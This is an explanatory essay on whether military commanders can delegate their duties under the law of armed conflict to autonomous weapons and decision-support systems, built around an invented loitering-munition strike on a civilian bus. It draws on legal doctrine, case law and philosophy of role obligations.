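# Can Military Commanders Delegate Their Duties to Machines?

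## What is a military commander responsible for, and which machines are in question?

A military commander is a person who has lawful authority over a military unit and responsibility for what it does. Under the law of armed conflict (the rules that limit how wars are fought, also called international humanitarian law, or IHL), commanders must judge whether an attack is lawful, supervise their troops, and prevent and punish war crimes. Armed forces now use machines for part of this work. Some suggest targets to an officer, and others find and strike targets after a soldier switches them on, without anyone approving the particular strike. How much of their duty commanders can delegate to such machines, and who is responsible when one kills the wrong people, are open questions in law and philosophy that governments have argued over for more than a decade.

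In an invented case, a brigade commander with a few thousand soldiers under her hears that enemy armour is moving through a valley. She authorises a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles an area until its sensors detect a match for its target, then dives onto the match. Her order limits the weapon to armoured vehicles within a box of six kilometres by four, for forty minutes. A staff officer has drawn the box on a map that shows the valley road as closed to civilians. A legal adviser has read the plan and raised no objection. A sergeant launches the weapon. Twenty-five minutes later it dives onto a bus full of civilians that has turned into the valley to avoid a crater on the main road. The bus's heat and outline look roughly like a troop carrier's to an infrared sensor.

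Nobody in the brigade chose the bus as a target. Which of her duties did the commander fulfil herself? Did the staff officer, the lawyer, the sergeant or the munition fulfil any of them for her?

### The duties of command

Armies and international lawyers define "commander" differently. U.S. Army Regulation 600-20 (2025) reserves the term for a commissioned or warrant officer who, by grade and assignment, exercises primary command authority over a military organisation or territory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, uses a much wider definition. Its casebook counts everyone from strategic leaders down to a non-commissioned soldier with a few subordinates, including people who act as commanders without formal appointment. Under the wider definition, the sergeant in the bus case may be a commander too, if he has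 a launch crew under him.

Many of commanders' duties under international law come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the ICRC publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States has never ratified it, but the ICRC holds that its central rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

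The duty that matters most for the bus is to plan and approve attacks with care. Article 57 places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which is broad enough to include the staff officer who drew the box as well as the commander who signed the order. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but the commander still decides whether to approve the attack.

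Commanders must also train and supervise their troops. Under Article 87 of the Protocol, states must require commanders to make sure that their troops know their obligations, in proportion to each commander's level of responsibility. An ICRC lesson for armed forces tells commanders to study the law, see that subordinates understand it, give clear and lawful orders, and never ignore a violation. The U.S. Army makes training a commander's top priority in peacetime and requires commanding officers to be vigilant in inspecting the conduct of the people under them.

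An army can change how strictly it holds commanders to this duty. In *Making law of war training optional is a recipe for disaster*, the law professor and retired Army officer Geoffrey Corn objects to a U.S. Army decision that lets junior commanders drop such training. He argues that since the Hague Convention of 1899 soldiers have had the legal privilege to fight only if they serve under responsible command, and that a commander who prepares troops for violence but not for its limits does not meet that condition. His article is an opinion piece, and he allows that a yearly class makes nobody an expert. But the link he draws between training and the right to fight explains why lawyers treat training as more than an administrative task. In the bus case, training would have included teaching the sergeant and the staff officer what the munition's sensor is liable to confuse with a troop carrier.

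When training fails, Article 87 requires commanders to act. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to break the law must take the steps necessary to stop them. If they have already broken it, the commander must, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings and report the matter to the competent authorities.

Commanders also have a duty to their own troops. American law, which the U.S. Army repeats in its regulation, requires commanding officers to safeguard the morale, physical well-being and general welfare of the people under their command. Discussions of autonomous weapons often overlook this duty, though it is one of the better reasons for using them. The brigade commander could have sent a patrol into the valley to look for the column. The patrol might have recognised a bus, but its soldiers would have been in danger if they had met the column.

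No one can do all of this alone for several thousand people, so armies use a chain of command, a single line of superiors and subordinates that carries orders down and reports up. Under the U.S. Army regulation, commanders assign portions of their responsibility and authority to subordinate commanders and staff, whom they may then hold responsible. But commanders keep overall responsibility: "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." Delegating a task therefore makes the subordinate responsible for it without relieving the commander of responsibility.

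The duty of judgement is spread along the chain of command. In a May 2026 memo, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, reminded his forces that protecting civilians is part of their job. According to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), he told them to distinguish between those who fight and those who do not, and to exercise judgement before using their weapons, "at every echelon, from the campaign plan to the individual tactical decision". His spokesman described the memo as a general reminder, so it probably added no new rule. But Cooper's instructions depend on there being a person at every echelon to receive them, and in the bus case no person made the last tactical decision, to strike that vehicle at that minute.

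### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

An attack has to satisfy the principles of distinction and proportionality, and the people who plan it must take precautions.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change with the circumstances. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper of October 2025, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way.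 A tank is a military objective by nature, so its status hardly varies. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, the attacker must presume that it is still serving them. People's status can change too. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are put out of action by a wound.

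Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on even a legitimate target is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander may destroy an enemy tank in an empty field with a large bomb. If the crew has parked the tank against an occupied block of flats, the same bomb would probably kill dozens of people, so the commander must find another way to destroy it or leave it alone. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, but the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand. Deaths that nobody could have foreseen therefore do not make an attack disproportionate, and a reckless attack is still unlawful if the flats happen to be empty.

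Precautions in attack are the steps that those who plan or decide upon an attack must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is the wrong one or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If destroying either of two railway bridges would stop the same supply train, and one of them stands in the middle of a town, the commander must choose the other.

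In the bus case, the hard questions are about precautions. The commander wanted to hit armoured vehicles, which are a legitimate target. How old was the map, and did anyone check that morning whether the road was still closed? Could the brigade have used a weapon whose operator would have seen a bus on the screen and steered away? The ICRC argues that if such a weapon was feasible and would have reduced the harm, the rules may have required the commander to choose it. Lawyers also dispute whether a human has to make these assessments or whether it is enough that they are made.

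### What the machines leave to a person

Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer. A better way to sort the machines is by what a human still has to do.

A remotely piloted drone leaves nearly everything to people. The pilot watches the camera picture, picks the target and fires. The pilot may be a continent away, and that distance may affect how well they judge.

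A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. It may process far more sensor data, intercepts and images than a staff could read. Suppose such a system had marked the bus as a probable troop carrier, and an officer had looked at the screen and approved the strike. A person would have chosen the bus, but might have merely accepted the computer's recommendation without exercising any judgment. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists over-reliance on the output as one of the dangers of these systems.

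The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to one or more targets without human intervention. (UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.) After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or some other physical signal. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user does not choose the particular object and will probably not know in advance which one it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. The brigade commander chose a target profile, an area on the map and a length of time.

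By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for a long time, and some are simple. A landmine qualifies, though its sensor may be a pressure plate and its target profile a weight. The ICRC also lists close-in weapon systems, which are ships' guns for shooting down incoming missiles; active protection systems, which do a similar job for armoured vehicles; and certain loitering munitions. Some of these weapons are autonomous in only one of their modes. A loitering munition falls outside the definition when its operator picks out a vehicle on the screen and the weapon only locks on and follows it, but falls inside when it searches a valley for targets on its own. Classifying a weapon therefore often requires knowing how the unit was using it.

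According to the ICRC, armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The ICRC campaigns for a treaty to restrict them, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate how carefully they are used. Mines are the main exception. Armies used them far less carefully, with results bad enough that most states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees military interest moving towards offensive loitering munitions, swarms and a broader range of targets. The bus case is part of that trend, because it involves a mobile weapon hunting vehicles, unsupervised, on a road that civilians can reach.

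### What one must do and what one answers for

"The commander is responsible" can mean two things. Forward-looking responsibility is what a person must do, such as check the map, train the sergeant or stop a crime. Backward-looking responsibility is what a person answers for once something has happened, by explaining it, taking the blame or going to prison. Article 87 of the Protocol covers the first kind, setting out what states must require of their commanders. Article 86 covers the second, setting out the conditions under which superiors face penalties after a subordinate has broken the law. When the penalties are criminal, this is called command responsibility, which the ICRC describes as the responsibility of a superior who does nothing to prevent or punish the war crimes of subordinates.

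A commander can fail in her duty without having any deaths to answer for. Suppose the staff officer had heard about the crater and told the commander that traffic was turning into the valley, and she launched anyway, but the bus broke down before it got there. She would have failed badly in her duty, though no one died. Now suppose that a patrol had confirmed the roadblock an hour earlier, that the brigade had tested the munition against civilian vehicles, and that the driver went round the barrier. The passengers would still have died, but the commander may have done everything the law required.

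The original facts fall somewhere in between. The ICRC gives a very similar example, in which a user activates an autonomous weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. On that view, the commander's legal position depends on what she could reasonably have expected on that road during those forty minutes, and on how hard she and her staff had tried to find out. Her own army may be stricter and hold her responsible for everything her command does, in which case she could lose her post over the bus without having committed a crime.

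## Why does a commander owe duties that other people do not?

A passer-by who saw the bus turning into the valley, and knew about the weapon, would have had some duty to wave it down, but only the brigade commander and her staff had a duty to find out beforehand whether buses might use that road. Philosophers call the latter kind of duty a role obligation, because it comes from holding a position such as parent, doctor or commander. They disagree about why role obligations are binding, and the answer affects whether anyone or anything else can carry them out.

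### Hart's ship's captain

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described these duties in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of his last voyage and lost his ship. Hart calls the captain "responsible" in four senses. He was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job (role-responsibility). He was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he blamed the winter storms (causal responsibility). The doctors thought he was sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). The courts held him responsible for his negligence, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility). Storms can be responsible only in the causal sense, and the munition that hit the bus was responsible in at least that sense.

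Hart used the term "role-responsibility" broadly. Anyone who holds a distinctive place in an organisation, with duties to look after other people or to advance the organisation's aims, is responsible for performing those duties. Hart even included two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, as Karin Boxer explains in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. But he did not count every duty as a responsibility. A soldier ordered to form fours has a duty to do it, yet nobody would normally call it one of his responsibilities. Hart's best guess at the reason was that responsibilities are fairly complex duties that need care and attention over a long period, and so make up a "sphere of responsibility".

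In the bus case, the sergeant's duty to launch on command was rather like a soldier's duty to form fours, a simple drill movement done on order. The commander was responsible for a much wider area, including the map, the training, the choice of weapon and the state of the road. The munition's task fell somewhere between the two, since it followed a simple instruction but did so for twenty-five minutes before striking.

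We use Hart's senses of "responsibility" together when we decide who is to blame for a harm. In the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, Deborah Johnson explains that people are typically to blame if they could understand and control what they were doing, did something they were not supposed to do (such as neglecting a duty of their role), and caused harm by doing it. So to judge whether the commander is to blame for the bus, we first need to know what her role required.

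Hart does not explain why the duties of a role should carry moral weight, and armies tend not to either. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, points out that Australian doctrine leaves ethical questions to the military commander but is "oddly silent" about where the commander's authority comes from. A regulation can require an officer to do something, but that does not show that he would be acting wrongly if he didn't. A gang of burglars may require its lookout to stay awake, yet he does nothing morally wrong by falling asleep.

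### Where the duty gets its force

Two hypothetical officers help distinguish the rival explanations. The volunteer applied for a commission and freely swore an oath. The conscript was an accountant until the state drafted him in wartime, under threat of prison, and trained him for twelve weeks. Each now commands thirty soldiers.

Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, takes its content from the role's function and gets its force from the role itself. Hardimon rejected what he called the standard view, on which people acquire such obligations by signing on for a job, and the obligations of roles they never chose are doubtful at best. He thought this view distorted much of ordinary morality, which includes the obligations of unchosen roles such as being a sister. On his account, an unchosen role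 can create obligations if it is reflectively acceptable, meaning that the person in it could reflect on its purpose and judge that people ought to fill it. He also thought the standard view overlooks how people identify with the roles they choose. A good surgeon, for example, stays late with a patient because she is a surgeon, probably without thinking about her contract.

On this account, the volunteer has obligations if his army is one he could endorse. The conscript's case is less certain, because he might well accept the role on reflection if his country is resisting an invasion but reject it if his country is the invader. This seems to make the duty depend too much on the officer's view of his post, since his thirty soldiers still need someone to tell them where the mines are even if he decides that the role is unacceptable.

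Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, a reply to Hardimon that first appeared in 1996, defends a restated version of the standard view as true. Simmons holds that an institution's rules have no moral force of their own and bind a person only through some moral reason from outside the institution, such as consent or fairness to others who are doing their share. Suppose an admirable residents' association appoints a man captain of its night patrol without asking him. He may agree that the patrol is useful and that somebody ought to lead it, and still ask why he must be the one to do so. A promise to lead it would explain why, but Hardimon's test does not obviously do so.

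The volunteer made a promise, but the conscript swore his oath under threat of prison, so it counts for little. Fairness might give the conscript a reason to serve, since other soldiers have protected him all his life. But Simmons has argued elsewhere that receiving a benefit creates no obligation unless the person accepted it. National defence is hard to decline, so the conscript may never have accepted it and may owe the army nothing. He would still have the duties that everyone has, including the duty not to kill innocent people.

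Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, offers an explanation that fits the conscript better. An army gives a commanding officer unusual power over her soldiers. They have to obey her, and she alone may know the full plan and the ground ahead. Moreau argues that this position in itself creates a heightened duty to look after their safety, whether or not the army is fair or its cause is just. An officer who concludes that she must stop fighting still has to lead her soldiers somewhere safe, get them supplies if she can, and explain her decision.

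The conscript has as much power over his thirty soldiers as the volunteer has, so he owes them the same care. Moreau argues in *Objectionable Obligations* that some duties are binding even though they arise from an injustice, so neglecting them is wrong even though fulfilling them may prolong the injustice. A conscript who keeps his platoon alive and effective in a war of aggression could be in this position.

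### What a role cannot permit

A commander's role also seems to permit acts, above all killing, that would be terrible crimes if anyone else did them. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, doubts that a role can make such acts permissible. He writes mostly about lawyers, politicians and business people, but he begins with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson performed his role well under Louis XVI and then under the Revolution, beheading each defeated faction in turn with the same professional detachment. Applbaum concludes that the rules of a role are whatever they happen to be, and that some roles can be performed well only by doing bad things.

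Applbaum then imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and poisons their neighbours for their own advantage. In Roland, everyone appoints a trustee, and the trustees do the same things to one another's clients and take pride in their professional ethics. The victims are no better off in Roland. Applbaum argues that institutions ordinarily cannot make it morally permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. A promise to a client cannot do so either, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. He also rejects the claim that the role performed the act and the person didn't, which he calls the "no-hands solution".

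Applbaum allows one exception, under strict conditions. When people willingly benefit from a competitive scheme, fairness can sometimes permit them to treat one another in ways that would otherwise be wrong. Soldiers on opposite sides might try to justify their treatment of each other this way, but it is hard to see how the argument could apply to the passengers on the bus, who had not joined any scheme.

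David Luban reached a similar position in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) by asking what it would take for a role to justify an act. One would have to justify the institution by the good it does, the role by the needs of the institution, the duty by the needs of the role, and the act by the duty. A weak step weakens the whole justification. Luban thought that the American adversary trial does too little good, compared with the alternatives, to excuse much of what lawyers do in its name. For the brigade commander, the steps would run from national defence, to having commanders, to a duty to stop enemy armour, to launching this munition over this road. The first three may be sound, but the last is doubtful if she could have stopped the column with a weapon whose operator would have recognised a bus.

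Whether the officer volunteered should make little difference to Applbaum or Luban. An officer could not acquire permission to kill civilians by promising to serve or because the state threatened him. The threat may be a reason to blame a conscript less, but he could not offer it to the victims as a justification.

### Duties up, down and outward

The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1981), in *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility*, considers a middle-ranking officer who makes tactical decisions in the field. The officer is responsible upward, to his superiors and through them to the people of his country, for winning battles and obeying orders. He is also responsible downward, to his soldiers, for not wasting their lives. Walzer calls these hierarchical responsibilities. He thinks they can be in tension but never really conflict, since there is one chain of command with one idea of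 victory. He applies this even to the trench attacks of the First World War, a way of fighting he thinks was mad. He holds that officers did not act unjustly if they prepared each attack carefully and called it off once it had clearly failed.

The officer is also responsible to everyone whose life his actions affect. He has this responsibility as a moral agent, as everyone does, and his position in the organisation cannot determine what it requires. A conscript has it as fully as a volunteer, because neither acquired it by joining the army. Boxer makes a related point about Hart, arguing that Hart's notion of a role must be widened until simply being a moral agent counts as one.

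Outward duties conflict with the duties a commander owes up and down the hierarchy. Walzer's example is President Truman, who said in a radio broadcast on 9 August 1945 that he had used the atomic bomb to end the war and save American lives. Those reasons covered everything he owed within the hierarchy but left out the people of Hiroshima. Walzer thinks that armies are fairly good at punishing looting, rape and massacre, because these are failures of discipline and make soldiers fight worse. When killing civilians helps to win, in his view, the hierarchy is working as designed and nobody in it has much reason to object. He notes that the judges at Nuremberg and the associated courts convicted no one for siege warfare or terror bombing. Courts have gone further since he wrote. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the general Stanislav Galić over the shelling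 and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

Walzer considers a civilian review board like those some cities have for their police, but concludes that it would not work because the civilians at risk are foreigners with no power over the army. He instead asks armies to change what they expect of officers. Officers must accept some added risk to their own soldiers for the sake of civilians, and armies should refuse to honour officers who won't, even when they win. He admits that he cannot say precisely how much risk they must accept.

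Autonomous weapons change this conflict because a commander can now risk a machine instead of a soldier. The brigade commander could have sent a cheap drone low over the valley to look at each vehicle, accepting that the enemy would probably shoot it down. That would have protected civilians and risked only equipment. Instead, she kept her patrol at home and left the risk with whoever was on the road.

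### What each account implies for delegation

If a duty exists to secure a result, anything that secures the result may be an acceptable substitute. Adams (2014) also uses the example of a ship's captain in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, and argues that the captain is responsible for getting everyone safely to their destination, not just for trying. An autopilot that keeps the ship off the rocks serves that purpose as well as a helmsman does. Moreau accepts that some roles exist for such reasons. People already have a duty to help others, for example, and the state makes them taxpayers as one way of meeting it, though another arrangement might have met it. If commanders have the job of protecting civilians only because somebody has to organise it, then a sensor that checks roads more reliably than a staff officer is a better way of doing the job. But a captain whose autopilot fails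 has not met his responsibility, however carefully he chose the autopilot.

Hardimon derives the content of a role's obligations from the role's function, so on his account, whether a commander can delegate duties to a machine depends on what commanders are for. A machine might do part of the job if commanders exist to apply force effectively and lawfully, but if they exist partly so that a person considers each killing, a machine can't do that part.

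If a volunteer's duty comes from a commitment, as Simmons would say, then it depends on what he committed to do. A guest who promises to bring wine to a wedding can have a shop deliver it, but one who promises to dance with the bride has to be there. American officers swear to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office", but the oath does not specify how much they must do in person. A conscript made no free promise, so he would not break a commitment of this kind by using a machine. This result is odd because it would give civilians more reason to expect a human decision from a volunteer army than from a conscript one.

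According to Moreau, an officer's relationship with her soldiers matters, and somebody else cannot take over her duty to protect them just by being better placed to do so. Moreau notes that the U.S. Army and Navy treat this duty as "non-delegable". That may mean that nobody else can do the work, or only that the officer keeps the duty when somebody else does it, and Moreau's example fits either meaning. The example is also about soldiers. The passengers on the bus did not obey the commander or look to her for orders. But the commander had the power to kill them, and if power over people is enough to create the duty, it may cover them too. If it is not enough, the commander's relationships give her a stronger reason to look after her troops in person than to judge targets in person.

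The legal scholar Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that the responsibility of public officials rests on their authority and power rather than their physical and mental capacities. This view could favour delegation, because officials routinely act through other people and remain responsible for what is done in their name. It could also count against delegation if the state gave its authority to this officer and nobody else, and some philosophers argue that only officials may do certain acts at all. However, Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that no rule can confer the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons. An army could give a machine a rank, but that would not enable it to explain to the passengers' families why it struck the bus.

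Applbaum's and Luban's doubts apply whether a person or a machine carries out the attack. If it would be wrong for the commander to fire on the bus, her rank does not make it right to send a machine that will fire on it. If destroying the column is justified, that is probably because of the threat the column poses, and it is not obvious why the justification should depend on whether a sergeant or a sensor picks out the vehicles.

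Walzer's outward duty is harder to pass on because the hierarchy did not create it. When a commander gives part of the planning to a staff officer, the officer also takes on a duty to the people on the road, and the commander's own duty to them is unchanged. When the commander lets a munition choose which vehicle to attack, no one else takes on a duty to those people.

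## What does it mean to delegate a duty?

Before the munition struck the bus, the brigade commander had given work to a staff officer, a legal adviser, a sergeant and the munition itself. In everyday speech, she delegated to all four, but what she handed over differed. "Delegate" can mean handing over a task, the authority to decide, the duty itself, or answerability for the outcome.

### What changes hands

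A task is a piece of work, and a commander can give it to anyone or anything able to do it. For example, a private or a camera on a pole could watch a valley road for an hour.

A person with authority to decide can make a choice that counts as the unit's decision. If a commander authorizes a staff officer to cancel a launch when he sees civilian traffic, the launch is off as soon as he cancels it, whether or not the commander would have agreed. A legal adviser without that authority can only object, and the commander can launch anyway.

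The munition is a harder case, because nobody had to approve its choice of the bus. It may have held authority to pick targets, or the commander may have already decided that the brigade would strike anything in the box that matched the profile, in which case the weapon only carried out her decision. We cannot tell which description is right from the software's permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a legal register of AI systems, points out that current protocols can prove that a system had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is legally responsible for it.

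A duty passes to someone when that person becomes bound to carry it out and does wrong by neglecting it. The giver usually stays bound too, so both people have the duty. Less often, the giver is released from it, and armed forces mark this with some ceremony. According to Semper Admin's *Article 0807 Legal Foundation*, an online guide to naval administration, an outgoing American commanding officer musters all hands, reads out the orders of detachment and turns over command, and the successor then reads out orders and assumes command.

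Answerability, or backward-looking responsibility, usually goes with the duty, but it doesn't have to. If a bakery's van driver knocks down a cyclist, the bakery may have to pay even though it chose and trained the driver carefully. People also can't get rid of answerability just by announcing that someone else has it. Even if the commander wrote the sergeant's name on every form, the commander would still have to explain what happened to the bus.

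### Can a machine owe a duty?

A commander can delegate a duty only to something that can have duties. It makes no sense to tell a landmine that it ought not to go off under a child, because a landmine cannot understand the requirement or act on it. The international relations scholar Toni Erskine (2024) holds more generally, in *AI and the future of IR*, that only a moral agent can have duties or deserve blame. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, understand what its actions will probably cause, evaluate its reasons for acting, and act on the result. A war criminal is also a moral agent in this sense, because the term refers to having these abilities, not to being good.

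On Erskine's account, states and other formal organisations can have this status, and some humans do not. Erskine's objection to machines is that they lack "reflexive autonomy", roughly the ability to examine one's own reasons and act on what one concludes. Erskine's examples of systems without it range from ChatGPT to the Super aEgis II, an armed robotic sentry tested in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Erskine regards them all as tools of the people and states that use them.

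The argument is convincing for the loitering munition, which compares a heat reading with a stored profile and has no reasons to examine. It is less convincing for the most capable AI systems. Erskine said in 2024 that the judgement would need reassessing as the technology developed, and AI systems have since become much better at planning long pieces of work and at giving reasons for what they do. A system can give reasons without acting on them, so better performance alone does not show that it meets the condition. But Erskine also criticises scholars who tie the agency of states to consciousness. If an organisation can owe duties without being conscious, a machine's lack of consciousness would not be enough to show that it cannot owe them.

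Legislators could declare that a machine has legal duties, as they have done for companies. But a company has directors who can read the law and change what the company does, and a munition has nothing comparable. Blycha and colleagues would instead register each AI system as a legal object, tied to one or more identified people or organisations who bear the duties.

If present machines cannot owe duties, a commander who tries to delegate a duty to one still has that duty herself. The danger is that she will think she has handed it over and stop attending to it. A staff officer who takes over watching the road knows that falling asleep would be wrong. If she uses a camera instead and its lens freezes, no one is at fault unless somebody had a duty to check the camera.

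### Authority may pass, responsibility may not

Officers usually learn an old military maxim that you can delegate authority but not responsibility. *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of the US Navy's regulations, makes the commanding officer's responsibility "absolute" except where competent authority has relieved the officer of it or the regulations provide otherwise. The same rule appears in federal law, under *32 C.F.R. § 700.802 Responsibility* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commanding officers may delegate authority to subordinates "for the execution of details", but this "shall in no way relieve" them of their continued responsibility for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the entire command. The Navy's regulations date from 1990 and are still in use; *Calendar Year 2025 Command Climate Assessments* (2025), a Navy message to the fleet, lists them among its references.

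The US Army's *Army Command Policy* (Regulation 600-20, April 2026 edition) keeps the rule that subordinates take on some of the responsibility but commanders "still retain the overall responsibility for the actions of their commands".

Even "absolute" responsibility has exceptions. A nautical pilot is a local expert who guides ships through difficult water, and the US Navy treats one as "merely an advisor" whose presence relieves nobody on the ship of their duties. In the Panama Canal, however, the pilot controls the ship's navigation and movement. Higher authority, not the commanding officer, creates that exception, and it gives control to another person. A decision-support system is like an ordinary pilot because the officer who takes its advice remains just as responsible.

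The Navy has applied the rule strictly. *The Culture of Command* (2019), a paper for the Naval War College by Commander Jessica Pyle, a Navy lawyer, examines the case of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald*, which collided with a merchant ship near Japan one night in June 2017, killing seven sailors. The captain had gone to bed. The two officers on the bridge misidentified the other ship, decided not to change course and recognised the danger about a minute before the collision. The senior of the two did not call the captain, although Navy procedures required it. The Navy nevertheless removed the captain from command and sent him to a court-martial, then dismissed the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance.

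Pyle then imagines that the captain had instead left an approved automated steering system in charge, and that it made the same mistake. Some people would find it less fair to hold him responsible, because a captain trains his officers and shapes how they behave but may have almost no control over how the software works. Pyle thinks that the machine should make no difference. He argues that if a captain answers for an unpredictable officer who may disobey, he should answer for no less when he relies on a system that follows its programming. This argument is reasonable for a steering system that applies fixed rules, but weaker for systems that learn from data, since their behaviour in unfamiliar situations can be hard to predict even for their makers.

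The maxim can also mislead, because "responsibility" can mean either having a duty or being answerable for what happens. The captain cannot have had a duty to steer while he slept. When he went to bed, he still had a duty to make sure that the ship was in safe hands and that someone would wake him if it wasn't. He answered for the collision, but that does not show that he neglected this duty. States at the United Nations have since applied similar language to machines, with the same ambiguity.

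### Two kinds of "non-delegable" duty

Lawyers use the term "non-delegable duty" in two ways. The first comes from tort law, the law on compensation for wrongs. In the UK Supreme Court case *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the claimant had suffered a serious brain injury at the age of ten, when she got into difficulties while swimming with her class during school hours. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent, but both worked for an outside contractor, and a body that hires a competent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's mistakes. The court had to decide whether the education authority's duty went beyond hiring a competent contractor.

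The court held that the duty stayed with the authority. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, explained that the work needed to perform such a duty is usually delegable, but "the duty itself remains the defendant's." The authority had to make sure that whoever taught the children took reasonable care, though it did not have to guarantee that no child would be harmed. The case went back to a lower court to establish what had happened at the pool.

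The UK Supreme Court limited this kind of duty. The claimant must be especially vulnerable or dependent, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no say in how the defendant carries out the duty. The defendant must have delegated part of the function it took on, and the negligence must have occurred in performing that function. So a school whose duty was only to arrange transport is not liable in this way for a careless bus driver, though it would be liable for carelessly choosing the bus company.

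Lord Sumption also quoted a 1938 case about a coal company's duty to provide a safe system of work. In that case, Lord Macmillan said that an owner who lacks the technical knowledge to manage the work must have someone else manage it, and remains liable. A commander who cannot interpret infrared images is in a similar position, and might do her duty badly if she insisted on reading them herself.

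Soldiers fit the conditions in *Woodland* better than the bus passengers do, because soldiers are under their commander's control before anything goes wrong, while the passengers were strangers to her. English law also imposes non-delegable duties to protect strangers from exceptionally dangerous work, such as work that creates hazards on a public road, and a circling warhead seems to fit this category. But Lord Sumption thought many of those cases rested on arbitrary distinctions, and courts are reluctant to judge battlefield decisions by the law of negligence. The comparison illustrates a type of duty but does not settle what she legally owed the passengers.

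The tort model is also difficult to apply to machines. The education authority would be liable only if somebody had been careless in teaching or guarding the children, but a munition cannot be careless. A court could instead ask whether the munition performed as well as a careful person would have, or whether the people who built, tested and launched it took enough care, and the two questions may have different answers.

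The second use of "non-delegable" comes from public law, which governs the powers of officials. Its maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". When a legislature gives a particular official a power that calls for judgement, the official may have to exercise that judgement in person unless the law allows otherwise. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a local dock board could not leave the power to suspend dockers to its port manager. The suspensions were void, whether or not the dockers had deserved them. The board went wrong simply by letting someone else decide, whereas the authority in the swimming case could use a contractor without breaching its duty, and would have owed nothing if the contractor's staff had taught the lesson carefully.

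The rule has many exceptions. British courts accept that civil servants normally take decisions in their minister's name, because no minister could take them all. The U.S. Code's *General authorization to delegate functions; publication of delegations* lets the President delegate functions to the heads of departments and to officials whom the Senate has confirmed, but the President remains responsible for what they do. The US Army's *Army Directive 2025-07* (2025) lets an officer who can convene a special court-martial delegate a limited waiver power to the first colonel in a command position, who may not delegate it further.

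An Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), deals more directly with machines. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off most of the interest on his debt. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to do so, because a decision required somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process. On their reasoning, a machine can produce a letter that looks like an official decision without anyone having exercised the legal power to make one. The third judge thought that the law should adapt to automated decisions. Courts elsewhere need not follow the majority, and legislatures can authorise automated decisions.

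### Seeing to it and doing it oneself

The two legal uses suggest a distinction that applies to duties in general. A see-to-it duty requires the duty-holder to ensure that something is done, by whatever suitable means, as with the duty to teach children to swim safely. A duty of personal performance is met only if the duty-holder personally does the act or makes the judgement. If someone or something else does the work perfectly at the duty-holder's request, and the duty-holder then owes nothing more, the duty was a see-to-it duty.

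A ship's log can involve both duties that a machine can fulfill and duties that an officer must perform personally. Under the US Navy's regulations, records from automated data-logging equipment satisfy the requirement to keep a deck log and an engineering log. But according to Semper Admin, outgoing commanding officers must sign all logs up to the date of their relief. They must also inspect the command with their successor, and a checklist is no substitute. The inspection presumably has to be personal so that the new commander sees the defects. A perfect inspection by drone would produce a better list of defects, but the new commander would not have looked at the ship.

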